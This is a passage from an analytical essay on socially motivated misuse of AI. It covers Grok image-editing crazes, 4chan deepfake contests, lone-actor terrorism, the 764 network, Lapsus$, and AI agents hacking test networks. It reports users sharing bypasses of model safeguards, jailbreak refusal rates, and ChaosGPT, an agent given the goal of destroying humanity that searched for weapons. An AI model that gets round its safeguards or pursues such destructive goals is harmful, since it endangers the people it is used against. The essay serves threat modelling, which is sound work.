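Imitation starts a wave of misuse because each visible example shows that the misuse is possible, that other people enjoy it and that nothing bad has happened to the person who did it. Musk's bikini picture showed all this to an enormous audience. The fourteenfold rise that followed is consistent with imitation, but his post also advertised a new feature, and many people may just have learned from it that Grok could edit photos. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on trolling is better evidence of imitation, because they randomly chose which participants saw other people's bad behaviour.

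As the novelty fades, players have to outdo one another to get attention, as in the invented campaign against Dana. Once everyone has seen a stranger on a sofa, the next player needs something more alarming, such as a stranger in the bedroom or police at the door.

A simple model shows how this produces a rise and a fall. Let *R* be the number of people each new player inspires to join the next day. Ten people start, and *R* is 3, so thirty join on the second day. The joke is then less fresh, so *R* drops to 2, and sixty join on the third. When *R* reaches 1, the number joining each day stops growing, and another sixty join on the fourth. At 0.5, only thirty join on the fifth, and the game soon dies out. Boredom alone is enough to lower *R* below 1. But a safeguard that lowered *R* on the second day would keep far more people from joining than the same safeguard on the fifth.

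It is uncertain how often boredom ends these waves. X imposed restrictions in January, barely a week after Musk's post, so nobody can tell how long the Grok craze would have lasted without them. The homeless man prank did give way to newer trends. *Everything We Know About the Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' Trend* (Roberson, 2026) reports that by 4 September 2026 people were posting AI pictures of the Cat in the Hat, a children's book character, menacing schools, and that police had made at least one arrest. Ten days later, *Creepy 'Cat in the Hat' trend targets schools* (Miller, 2026) reported several arrests of juveniles. The move from frightening one's mother to frightening a school may not be escalation, though it looks like it, because different people may have been involved.

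The older prank did not disappear completely. In August 2026, WCBM's *North Bethesda woman to pay $1K to police* (2026) reported that a Maryland woman had used AI to fake a home invasion.

Some people also continue after the crowd has left. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after X's restrictions. In roughly 3 per cent of the about 50,000 conversations where Grok made an image, it produced a sexualised picture of a real person at a user's request. The share varied from day to day but did not decline over the five weeks.

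These cases came from 839 users. The 170 repeat users accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine people accounted for a fifth. Somebody who makes such requests week after week is probably not seeking novelty. They may want the images for sexual use, or have a regular audience that still enjoys them. Fontana and colleagues have no data from January, so it is unknown whether these users joined the original craze or arrived later. Their 3 per cent also can't be compared with the January estimates to measure the decline, because they counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, while the earlier counts included any sexualised image.

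Forums can put off boredom for longer because each request brings a new target. *From Celebrities to Anyone* found 16,876 requests for sexual fakes on one 4chan board in 41 days. Sixty-one makers who posted under a name produced a fifth of the fakes, and the busiest made 780. Requests peaked when that maker opened new threads. The researchers think his presence may have encouraged people to ask, but he could also have chosen times when the board was busy. They infer that such makers want recognition, but some also advertised paid work, so their free pictures may have been samples.

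Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 posts from a different 4chan community in *It Takes a Forum*. About one post in 13 praised someone's picture or tool, while about one in 75 criticised. More than 95 per cent of posts were anonymous, so lasting status is an unlikely motive for most users. An anonymous maker can enjoy a compliment, as one did in the Swift thread, but can't easily build a reputation on it. Approval and company seem more plausible rewards for anonymous makers, while status seems more plausible for the few users who give names.

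Users often joined the forum's conversations before they made any fakes. Medeiros and colleagues could follow 71 named users who began in another role and later posted fakes, and 66 of them had started by chatting and reacting. More than half had also exchanged posts with someone who taught newcomers. This doesn't prove that the forum recruited them, since people who already planned to make fakes might well spend time there first. Still, a threat model that began with a skilled person and a target would leave out the weeks when that person was only chatting and reacting.

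### Do groups help by exposing weaknesses?

Many security testers would reply that these games help developers. People will find the weaknesses anyway, and a crowd finds them early and in public, whereas a criminal could quietly use the same flaw for months. Tay's attackers exposed its weakness within a day. Inie and colleagues report that the first public bypasses appeared within hours of each big chatbot release, and that developers used the collections that hobbyists had published, while even professional testers borrowed from Twitter.

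The table of user-days gives a rough way to check this. A criminal who keeps a bypass secret for 100 days accounts for 100 user-days. A group that doubles in size daily reaches 63 user-days if the developer fixes the bypass after six days, and 127 if the fix takes seven, so the noisy group does less harm only if the fix comes within six days. This assumes every use is equally harmful, but one day of a determined extortionist's work could easily do more harm than many days of showing off.

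How quickly a developer fixes a bypass depends on when it learns of the bypass and whether it can fix it. The Swift images were on 4chan for 12 days before they appeared on X, and the reported responses from Microsoft and X came after the images had gone viral. Monitoring is also harder when groups move out of public view. Medeiros and colleagues found that experienced members moved to Session, an encrypted messaging app, to share pictures they considered too extreme for the forum. Much of the software behind sexual fakes is open, so people run it on their own computers, where no company can fix it.

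The reply is therefore strong for the people Inie and colleagues interviewed, who published odd text and wanted developers to see it, but weak for the Swift contest, which harmed Swift and the other women without their consent. Testers can enjoy competing without a victim. Inie and colleagues describe HackAPrompt, a worldwide contest in which players usually had to make a model print a short boast. It offered rivalry and a hard puzzle without hurting anyone. Such a contest could draw away players who mainly want to beat a safeguard, but it might not interest the man who complained about the swimsuit.

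## Do people who carry out attacks alone act for a group?

Most of the lone attackers whom researchers have studied had contact with people who shared their views, and most told somebody something beforehand, although the phrase "lone wolf" implies that such attackers don't want an audience. It is harder to show that they attacked to impress those people or to belong among them. Someone who plans a shooting or bombing alone also has a less obvious audience than people who joined the 4chan contest or the homeless man prank, who could see theirs react.

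### How alone are they?

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no common profile. Many were socially isolated, but they regularly took part in observable activities with a pressure group, social movement or terrorist organisation.

*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) looked in more detail at 55 people in Europe and North America who had attacked alone or were well on the way to doing so. Sixty-two per cent had contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 31 per cent had at some point taken part in such a group. Other people helped 29 per cent prepare, for instance with advice on weapons. But someone else pressed or guided the attacker to act in only two of the 55 cases. The typical attacker got ideas and sometimes help from others, but decided to act himself.

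Confidential British police files show a similar pattern. In *What do closed source data tell us about lone-actor terrorist behaviour?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues found that of 49 attackers and would-be attackers, 51 per cent had dealt with members of a wider network face to face and 59 per cent had done so online. Police files are better evidence than news reports, but the sample includes some pairs and some people who took orders from an organisation, so not all of them were lone actors in the sense used here.

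Some attackers were alone because nobody would join them. *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017) describes Brunon Kwiecien, whom Polish police arrested in 2012 on suspicion of planning to attack parliament. He had apparently tried to recruit others first. Many lone attackers had poor social skills, and some thought too highly of themselves to trust anyone else with an attack. Schuurman and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to drop the "lone wolf" category. Its best-known examples, Anders Breivik and the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski, were unusually isolated and capable.

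These studies overlap, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. *End of the Lone Wolf* refers to 125 cases, but its percentages match those for the 55, which suggests that they come from the smaller sample. Most of the 55 came from the 119 in *Bombing Alone*, and the researchers chose them because sources described their planning in detail. Attackers who talked to friends leave more for courts and journalists to describe, so the sample probably overstates how sociable lone attackers are.

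### What attackers tell other people

An attacker who tells others about an intention before acting is engaging in what threat assessors call leakage. Many researchers use the word more broadly, to include extreme opinions and accidental clues. RUSI (2016), a British defence think tank, counted any sign of extreme views or of an intention to act. Estimates vary greatly with the definition and the sample:

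| Sample | What other people knew or heard | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 119 lone-actor terrorists | Family and friends knew of the intention to attack | 64% |
| 119 lone-actor terrorists | Others knew details of the preparations | 58% |
| 55 lone actors | The attacker's extremist convictions | 86% |
| 55 lone actors | A wish to carry out some unspecified attack | About 33% |
| 55 lone actors | A specific plan, such as whom he would kill | 26% |
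| 49 British cases | A desire to hurt others | 74% |
| 120 European lone actors | Extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |

The figures of 86 and 46 per cent both include people who only voiced extreme views, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. The 86 per cent comes from cases with unusually rich records. RUSI's lower figure may partly reflect leaks that nobody reported, and the true share could lie between the two.

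The gap between 58 and 26 per cent is easier to explain, because the first figure covers anything other people knew, however they found out, while the second covers only what the attacker disclosed. *Bombing Alone* also includes some pairs, and an attacker with a partner must have told someone.

Attackers often start talking about their views and intentions long before they have a plan. In the 55 cases, they typically mixed with radicals first, then voiced their convictions, then mentioned wanting to attack, and only then began most of their preparations. This process took months or years. Those who revealed a specific plan mostly did so offline.

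A man who tells his brother he is going to "do something big" may want admiration, help, permission or somebody to stop him, or he may just be careless, so leakage alone doesn't prove that an attacker wants an audience. Schuurman and colleagues mention inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy, and only the last is a status motive. Just 26 per cent of their sample took steps to keep the plot secret, which is consistent with all three. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to record what the attacker hoped the listener would do and how he reacted when the listener was unimpressed.

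### How status and belonging draw people in

Radicalisation means moving towards more extreme beliefs, feelings or behaviour in support of one side of a political conflict. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) describes twelve ways this happens to individuals, groups and whole populations. Their later account, *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, includes "status and thrill seeking". A militant group can offer young men danger, a secret society and far more fame than they could expect from ordinary life. The group's ideology matters less to recruits who want these things.

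One example is Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who rose through a prison gang by beating his rivals and later led al-Qaeda in Iraq. He released videos of beheadings even though Osama bin Laden's deputy had asked him not to alienate other Muslims. Cases like this are useful because seeking status and serving the cause called for different actions. A man who cared only about the cause should have stopped when his superiors told him the videos were harming it. But al-Zarqawi may also have disagreed with them about what would help.

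The wish to belong can motivate people who don't want fame. Some people join a militant group to be with a friend or lover, and may do extreme things without holding extreme beliefs. Sophia Perovskaya, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary, objected to some of her group's ideas but took part in its assassination attempts out of loyalty to her lover. Others join after a death, a move abroad or the loss of a job has left them isolated. If the group that offers them company has an ideology, accepting it may seem worthwhile.

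Status and belonging also affect groups that are already radical. When like-minded people discuss an issue, their average opinion tends to become more extreme. This happens partly because they hear new arguments for the view they already hold, and partly because members with more extreme views seem more admirable, so the others move towards them. The fans abusing Dana could become crueller in this way even if nobody intended it.

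The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues combine these ideas in a theory of the "quest for significance", the wish to matter and to have other people's respect. Humiliation or a chance to become a hero can make this wish urgent. According to the theory, this wish leads to violence when a person also accepts a story in which violence earns respect and knows people who would give that respect. Nearly everyone wants to matter, so the story and the people must explain most of why only some people become violent.

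The best evidence about status compares violent extremists with peaceful people who share many of their views. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) describes research by Bartlett, Birdwell and King on 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda and 28 non-violent Muslim radicals. Both groups tended to distrust their governments and feel excluded from society. Those who became violent had often experienced peer pressure and lived by a code of honour under which violence could earn status. The samples are small, though, and the terrorists weren't necessarily lone actors, so the comparison can't show that status has the same effect on someone who attacks alone.

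Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give status. The abstract of Moskalenko and McCauley's chapter *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (2026) lists grievances, love for radicalised friends and relatives, and social disconnection among the reasons individuals become violent, but doesn't mention status seeking. The omission is weak evidence that they changed their minds, but it suggests that belonging is at least as important as status in their theory.

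### Fame and imitation

An attacker can also want recognition from strangers, including people who will hear of him only after his death. In 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs*, a review of research on extreme beliefs, quotes Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, on young loners who are "desperate for notoriety". Starmer was describing a type of attacker, so the quotation is not evidence of what the Southport attacker wanted.

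Prosecutors found no evidence that the Southport killer wanted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so in law his attack was not terrorism. The United Kingdom's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2025) accepted that conclusion and listed ten other cases of lone actors who used or threatened extreme violence but did not face terrorism charges. The lack of a political cause does not show that any of them wanted fame, because they might have had a private grievance, enjoyed violence or been seriously ill.

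Researchers who study lone-actor terrorists choose people who had a cause, so their samples are unlikely to include someone who kills only for notoriety. *Disaggregating Lone-Actor Grievance-Fuelled Violence* (2022) partly fills this gap by analysing 68 American lone-actor terrorists together with 115 people who committed mass murder alone. But its umbrella term, "grievance-fuelled violence", still implies a grievance, which a fame seeker may not have.

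There is better evidence that attackers imitate one another. In the British police files, nearly 35 per cent of the 49 people had posted online that they wanted to copy other terrorists, and 29 per cent had read material about other lone attackers. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) studies the man who killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018. It traces the attack's influence in the writings of later attackers and of Terrorgram, a network of extremist channels on Telegram.

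Imitation gives a lone attacker a kind of group to join, even if he never meets its members. He can name his predecessors, write for his successors and expect strangers to remember him. But his reasons may also be practical. He may copy a predecessor because the method worked, or seek publicity to inspire more attacks for the cause. A status motive would be clearer if he planned how people would remember him but showed little interest in what the attack would achieve.

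### 764 and the Com

The clearest examples of violence for status come from an online scene called the Com. Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) divides this loose collection of groups into three branches. One carries out hacking and online harassment, another grooms and extorts mostly underage girls, and the third commits arson, stabbings and murders. Its members often have no clear goal, and Europol says the pursuit of status and recognition is "often a key driver".

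The best-known extortion network is 764. Members befriend vulnerable young people online and then blackmail them into hurting themselves or performing sexual acts. They record this and use the recording to demand something worse. American prosecutors say that members also collect and trade the recordings, and use them to recruit people and maintain their standing. An ordinary extortionist has no reason to publish the material if the victim pays, but a member of 764 can gain from showing it to other members whatever the victim does.

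Officials disagree about what these people want. The news agency IANS (2026) reports in *US* that the FBI's deputy director told Congress in November 2026 that "nihilistic violent extremists" were driven by hostility towards society and a desire to destabilise it. Destabilising society is a practical goal by the definitions used here. Europol says some members want this, but it also mentions sexual interest, misogyny, satanism and an attraction to violence. Neither agency gives figures for how common each motive is.

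Classifying people by what they do is one way to avoid the disagreement. *Digital Malevolence* (Ewing and Speckhard, 2026) proposes a framework based on behaviour because extremist movements increasingly lack a coherent ideology. Such a framework could help police recognise grooming whatever the groomer believes. It would be less useful for predicting what makes him stop, because someone who wants status may leave when his friends do, while someone who enjoys cruelty may find new victims elsewhere.

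The scale is also uncertain:

- In May 2025, ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025) put the number of investigations into the network at more than 250.
- NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from an American counter-terrorism research centre, gives more than 350 in December 2025 for 764 and similar groups.
- The deputy director's figure in November 2026 was more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, an increase of about 85 per cent during the year.

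These numbers don't form a single series. If cases rose by 85 per cent to 1,474, there were about 800 at the start of the year, more than twice the December figure. The later count probably includes more kinds of case. It also measures investigations, which can increase because the FBI is looking harder.

In December 2025, Canada became the first country to list 764 as a terrorist entity. The United States had no equivalent designation, which NCITE says limited the charges prosecutors could bring. *Leader of 764 pleads guilty, faces up to 30 years in prison* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Prasan Nepal, who ran the network for almost four years, pleaded guilty in October 2026. *Jail time for Maine child in 764 marks turning point* (Kapko, 2026), published a month before the plea, describes the first federal case of its kind to put a child in jail, so some of the offenders are about the same age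 as their victims.

There is little public evidence about how 764 uses AI. Europol reports that terrorists and violent extremists in general use AI to make propaganda and recruit people, and have used it for preliminary research before attacks. They also share ways to get round safeguards. But Europol doesn't link any of this to 764 or the Com. Members could use sexual deepfakes for blackmail, but that is a guess.

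### Political aims are still common

Most terrorist attacks in Europe still have a recognisable political or religious cause. European Union countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025. They attributed 24 to jihadists, 12 to left-wing extremists and anarchists, and 5 to right-wing extremists. They classed the remaining 4 as having other or unspecified motives. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks.

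This is good evidence against the idea that terrorists are mostly show-offs, but the figures can't measure how much violence serves no cause. European law defines terrorism by aims such as intimidating a population or coercing a government. A stabbing to impress an online group may fall outside that definition, in which case police would record it as an ordinary crime. Europol says that some acts linked to the Com are missing from the terrorism figures for this reason.

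The same person can also be motivated by both a cause and a wish for status. Europol describes some young extremists as having only a superficial grasp of their ideology. Such a person might choose a cause because his friends admire it, and come to believe in it later. In a threat model, his political aim would still help predict his target, while his friends might help predict when he talks about an attack and whether he carries it out.

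### Most people who talk about violence never commit it

Many people want status or hold extreme opinions, but very few kill for either. McCauley and Moskalenko describe separate pyramids of opinions and actions, with people who feel a duty to fight at the top of the first and terrorists at the top of the second. START's *Understanding Political Radicalization* quotes their estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Some people also act without holding radical ideas, which was partly true of Perovskaya.

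Many people can believe a conspiracy theory without acting on it, as QAnon shows. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) note in *QAnon* that millions of Americans shared its beliefs and that some of its followers stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, but they judge the threat of radical action from QAnon's followers to be relatively small.

Personality has the same limitation as a predictor. *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with 2,108 members of the public and found that the terrorists were more likely to seek thrills and to have poor self-control. But so many ordinary people share these traits that almost everyone who has them is harmless.

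A calculation with invented numbers shows how this affects leakage. Suppose 200,000 people in a country voice extremist views and ten of them will attack. If 26 per cent of attackers reveal a specific plan, about three of the ten will. If one in 1,000 of the others makes an equally specific threat to sound frightening, that adds 200 people. Only about 1.5 per cent of the people making specific threats would be attackers. A wish to impress people makes this problem worse by producing threats from people who never intended to act.

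### Could the wish for status lead to mass killing?

The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux describe a "need for chaos", a wish to tear down the political order in the hope of gaining status. They found it especially among people who care about status but feel pushed to the margins of society. People with low status have less to lose if upheaval changes everyone's position.

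Across eight studies of Americans, this need strongly predicted willingness to share hostile political rumours. It is a plausible motive for wanting a disaster. But sharing a rumour takes seconds and carries almost no risk, so the studies can't show how many people with this need would hurt anyone, let alone spend a year building a weapon.

Duration is a serious obstacle for someone who wants attention. Suppose that each month there is a chance *q* that he tells somebody who reports him. His chance of remaining undetected for *m* months is

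chance of remaining undetected = (1 − *q*)ᵐ

If *q* is 10 per cent, someone who plans a knife attack for a week has about a 98 per cent chance of going undetected, while someone who needs a year to build a weapon has a 28 per cent chance. A more secretive person, with a *q* of 1 per cent, would have an 89 per cent chance over that year. These numbers are invented, but the pattern agrees with the finding by Schuurman and colleagues that attackers who protect their secrets tend to be more lethal.

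The wish for lasting fame is more compatible with a slow, deadly project than the wish for daily approval. Someone who wants fame after his death can keep quiet for a year and still expect an audience, whereas a member of 764 wants his friends' approval this week, so he has to show them something.

A group can give its members recognition while keeping its activities secret. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, recruited trained scientists, made the nerve agent sarin and gave senior members ministerial titles. Members could earn standing from their leader and one another without telling outsiders what they were doing. In March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

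Aum is good evidence that a close group can sustain such a project, but weak evidence that status was the cause. Its leader preached that the end of the world was coming, and the group attacked when it expected a police raid. It also had money, land and skilled chemists, which few online groups have. Each extra member also adds to the risk that someone will talk. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot each month, the chance of remaining undetected for a year is 89 per cent for one person and about 30 per cent for a group of ten. Aum reduced that risk by keeping many members in closed communities.

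AI could change this balance by replacing some of the people an attacker needs. In the 55 cases, 29 per cent of the attackers had help preparing, and any helper could have gone to the police. An attacker who asks a chatbot doesn't need to tell a friend, although the company may see the conversation and could report him. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, identifies at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews in which militants from Boko Haram, an organised jihadist group, said they used AI "a lot". A threat model that covered only attention seekers would miss these militants.

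AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also make it easier for people to act on what they say. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity and showed its progress on YouTube and Twitter. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons and posted menacing remarks, but it did no known damage. The publicity suggests that this was a stunt, since someone who seriously wanted to destroy humanity would have good reason to hide the attempt.

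Someone who boasts of planning an attack still has to get a weapon, travel and face the victims, and can lose his nerve at any point. Someone who gives an AI agent a destructive goal only has to type it once. ChaosGPT was harmless because the agent was bad at the task, and agents have become far more capable since. If someone made the same kind of joke with a capable agent that lacked effective safeguards, people could get hurt even though they never meant it seriously.

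## Can showing off lead to serious hacking with AI?

Showing off can lead to serious hacking. Teenagers who wanted attention were breaking into large companies before ChatGPT existed. These attacks used to take some skill, and most young hackers never managed one. AI could let people with little skill attack companies they could never have threatened before, but it could also make hacking so easy that it no longer impresses anyone.

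### From game cheats to crime

Many young British hackers start with video games. The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on fairly few interviews with offenders, along with police intelligence and academic studies. According to Help Net Security's *What motivates youngsters to get into cybercrime?*, some offenders began on websites for cheating at games or modifying them, then moved to criminal hacking forums. They cared less about money than about completing a challenge and proving themselves to their peers online. One offender, who told officers that hacking "made me popular", later went to jail for fraud as well as hacking, so money probably mattered at some point too.

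Five years later, the National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) described much the same route. Someone knocks a young player offline mid-game with a denial-of-service attack, which floods the player's connection with traffic. The victim wants to know how it happened, finds a website that sells such attacks, and buys one to get revenge or to win. He can learn how to use the tools from videos, and gaming forums often have hacking sections where he can learn from more experienced people.

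The agency judged it likely, which it defines as a 55 to 75 per cent chance, that "the sense of belonging and kudos" is a key reason young people develop their skills and commit worse offences. It gave a 40 to 50 per cent chance that interest in technology is the main reason they move on to more serious crime. These judgements could both be right, because a young person can enjoy solving a puzzle and also want their friends to know they solved it.

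Few young people who start this way go on to serious hacking. A separate National Crime Agency survey found that 20 per cent of children aged 10 to 16 did things online that broke the Computer Misuse Act, the UK's main hacking law. Of 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents, eight (12 per cent) went on to more serious computer crime. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be about 6 to 22 per cent. Most young offenders stopped after the police contacted them or when they left the social circle that encouraged them.

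The agency writes in its summary that most people who use paid denial-of-service attacks in games don't know this is a crime, but later writes that only a minority are unaware of it. The difference matters because a boy who thinks the attack is part of the game isn't trying to impress anyone by breaking the law.

### When hacking becomes a job

Money can become a motive early. Some games let players turn in-game currency into real money. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes how this and a lack of adult supervision draw adolescents into online crime. The Board, a panel of US officials and company security experts, also found that gangs recruit minors because courts punish them less severely than adults.

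A good reputation can bring in money, since someone buying stolen data from a stranger has little else to judge the seller by. A young hacker may move gradually from wanting admiration to wanting an income, but his work changes once he has customers.

Much cybercrime now consists of services sold to less skilled criminals, such as denial-of-service attacks or access to hijacked computers. Collier, Clayton and colleagues, in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, described the tedious administration and maintenance these services require. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, the researchers' summary of a later version of the study, compares much of the work to a job in customer service. It concludes that burnout is far more likely than the justice system to make people leave cybercrime.

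Someone who came for excitement and admiration has little reason to stay in such a job, because answering customers' complaints about a server brings neither. The pay is often poor too. A person who mainly wants status might therefore give up, or avoid the routine work and attack somebody famous.

### Lapsus$

From late 2021, Lapsus$ attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. It stole source code and demanded payments, but rarely followed up on the demands. In April 2022, the group had eight to ten known members, based mainly in the UK and Brazil, and several were juveniles. A researcher told the Board that one member had posted about breaking into networks when only 11 or 12.

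Lapsus$ and similar groups tricked employees, bought stolen passwords and took over phone numbers by "SIM swapping", none of which required newly discovered software flaws. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move the victim's number to the criminal's SIM card, and then receives the victim's login codes. Some criminals paid phone-shop staff as little as $500 to $1,000 to do this.

Lapsus$ was unusual because it did so much in public. Tens of thousands of people followed its Telegram channel, where it announced attacks, tried to recruit employees of target companies, and ran polls on whom to attack next. Such a poll warns the companies on the list, which gives a thief good reason not to run one, but it makes sense for people who want an audience to take part. When followers help choose targets, a threat model that predicts targets only from the value of their data could miss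 the next victim.

The group claimed it only wanted money. The Board's chair and deputy chair thought the group "seemed to work at various times for notoriety, financial gain, or amusement". Politics may also have been a motive for an attack on Brazil's health ministry, given messages opposing the country's Covid-19 policies. The Board could not tell whether members had different motives.

The deepfake makers made their motives sound less serious by saying they were joking. Lapsus$ may have done the opposite by claiming to want money, which can sound more professional among criminals than wanting attention. Notoriety can also be profitable, and security researchers told the Board that attacking and shaming famous companies made Lapsus$ more credible among other criminals. But a group that mainly wanted money should have pursued its ransom demands, so the group's neglect of them is better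 evidence of a social motive than its own statements are.

Police in London announced seven arrests on 24 March 2022. Five days later, Lapsus$ posted that it was "back from vacation", with a screenshot of stolen data. The FBI last saw the group active that September and thought it had probably gone quiet because of the arrests. Lapsus$ did all this without ChatGPT, which was released two months later.

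### What the newest models can do

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports a test on the institute's hardest "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks. The designers had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find one. The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

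A teenager could save up $168, but he would face obstacles that the models did not:

| In the test | Outside the test |
|---|---|
| The model's safeguards against hacking were off | The public version refuses many requests, and OpenAI restricts accounts it considers risky |
| No security team was defending the network | Some companies would notice the attack and respond |
| A setup error gave the model extra access at the start | The attacker would have to get that access himself, perhaps by tricking an employee |

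The safeguards have improved along with the models. OpenAI tested how often its models refused when people used bypasses to ask for forbidden hacking help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one request in twelve still got through. This doesn't mean one attack in twelve would succeed, since breaking into a network can take many requests and OpenAI may notice the pattern. But someone who found a reliable bypass could share it, as the 4chan contestants did.

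A second set of tests, run by the security company Irregular, also shows a large improvement, but with clearer limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular asked models to find new weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite".

People who want attention quickly may care more about the speed than the price. Five hours is also far below the two-week minimum for an attempt to count in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

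AI could also let people skip the stage at which most young offenders stop. The National Crime Agency describes breaking into a network as a marked step up from buying a denial-of-service attack, because it takes real interest in computers and a wish to learn. Suppose that 1,000 young people buy such attacks and 12 per cent, or 120, go on to more serious crime. If an AI agent led one in twenty of the other 880 to do the same, that would add 44 people, an increase of more than a third. The one in twenty is invented, and the true figure depends on how many of the 880 stopped because they lacked skill. Those who stopped because the police visited or because they found new friends might not come back if hacking became easier.

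### What people on criminal forums do with AI

Until mid-2026, AI had given beginners on criminal forums little help. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025 that mentioned AI or related terms, and studied about 3,200 closely. They later added posts up to July 2026.

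Beginners had little use for AI coding tools because they could already get ready-made attack scripts. Experienced programmers saved some time on ordinary coding but had to check the results. Forum members were excited about "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these had helped beginners make working tools. People who said they had developed one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. After late 2024, members complained that ways around mainstream models' safeguards were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most.

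In early 2026 many forum members began using Claude for general programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from AI without expertise. People who used AI to finish software projects often found that they couldn't make money from them.

People also use these forums to make friends and earn respect. Newcomers valued the company and shared identity as much as the knowledge, and they disliked the idea of learning from a chatbot. This is some evidence against the fear that a chatbot could replace the whole route from beginner to criminal. But newcomers could still learn the skills from a chatbot while using a forum for company.

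Some members tried to gain status directly by posting long chatbot-written explanations of basic security topics. Others noticed, and one warned that doing this would make members look foolish. When someone posted instructions for using AI to disguise malicious software, an experienced member joked that such work would make a security analyst's job easy.

Forum members disagreed about whether using AI to write code was "skiddy", an insult for people who run other people's tools without understanding them. Some called it lazy. Others argued that only a skilled person could use AI well, an argument that lets experts use it without losing status. By 2026 AI had become normal on fraud forums but remained controversial on programming forums, where members claimed to recognise AI-written code by its style.

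Hughes and colleagues base part of their conclusion on a lack of evidence. They reason that anyone with a reliable way to gain skills from AI would have earned prestige by demonstrating it, so they should have found more evidence of success. This argument is fair for people who want status, but weaker for someone who wants money and would rather not teach competitors, and for anyone who expects ridicule for using AI. The researchers also studied forums that anyone can join, so they could have missed what closed groups were doing.

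Their data also end before OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the tools that disappointed beginners were not the ones that beat the AI Security Institute's network. Beginners need skill to find the mistakes in a chatbot's code, but they might need only to give an instruction to an agent that can find its own way through a network. The forum evidence is a good guide to how these communities treat new tools, but not to what beginners could do with a capable agent whose safeguards had failed.

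### Would easy hacking still impress anyone?

Hacking has traditionally earned respect because few people could do it. If anyone can break into a company for $168, admiration for the skill will probably fade, and people who wanted that admiration will probably look for it elsewhere. The scorn on the programming forums suggests this has already begun.

Denial-of-service attacks are a precedent, because paid services have made them easy too. Forum members dismissed these services as unskilled more consistently than they now dismiss AI. Young people bought the attacks anyway, because they wanted to beat or punish another player and didn't need a hacker's respect. The National Crime Agency cites an estimate that gaming accounted for about 36 per cent of denial-of-service activity in 2019. Contempt from skilled hackers didn't make the attacks rare, though nobody knows how many more there would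 have been without it.

Lapsus$ is an even better reason to doubt that people would stop hacking if it no longer earned them prestige for skill. Its methods were mostly well known, and it became notorious for its victims and its boldness. Suppose a seventeen-year-old uses an AI agent to break into a games studio's network and posts the ending of its next game. Skilled hackers may sneer that the agent did all the work, but millions of fans will still want to see the ending, and his friends at school may be impressed that he dared to do it.

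Leaks lose their novelty, and some people might then choose a more shocking target, such as a hospital. People could also come to admire a new skill. Hughes and colleagues suggest that AI might bring back the celebrated solo hacker, whose talent would be getting the best out of AI systems.

Both views are partly right, but they concern different audiences. Easier hacking will probably reduce the prestige of technical skill among people who have it, but a famous victim will still attract nearly as much attention from everyone else. That attention was enough for Lapsus$ to gather tens of thousands of followers. If capable agents become available without effective safeguards, more show-offs will probably commit serious intrusions, though the evidence doesn't show how many.

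An inexperienced attacker could also do more damage than he intended. If a boy tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and bring back something funny, he may not know what else it has changed or switched off, whereas a skilled hacker who wants to embarrass the hospital may know which systems to leave alone.

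## How much AI misuse is done for social reasons?

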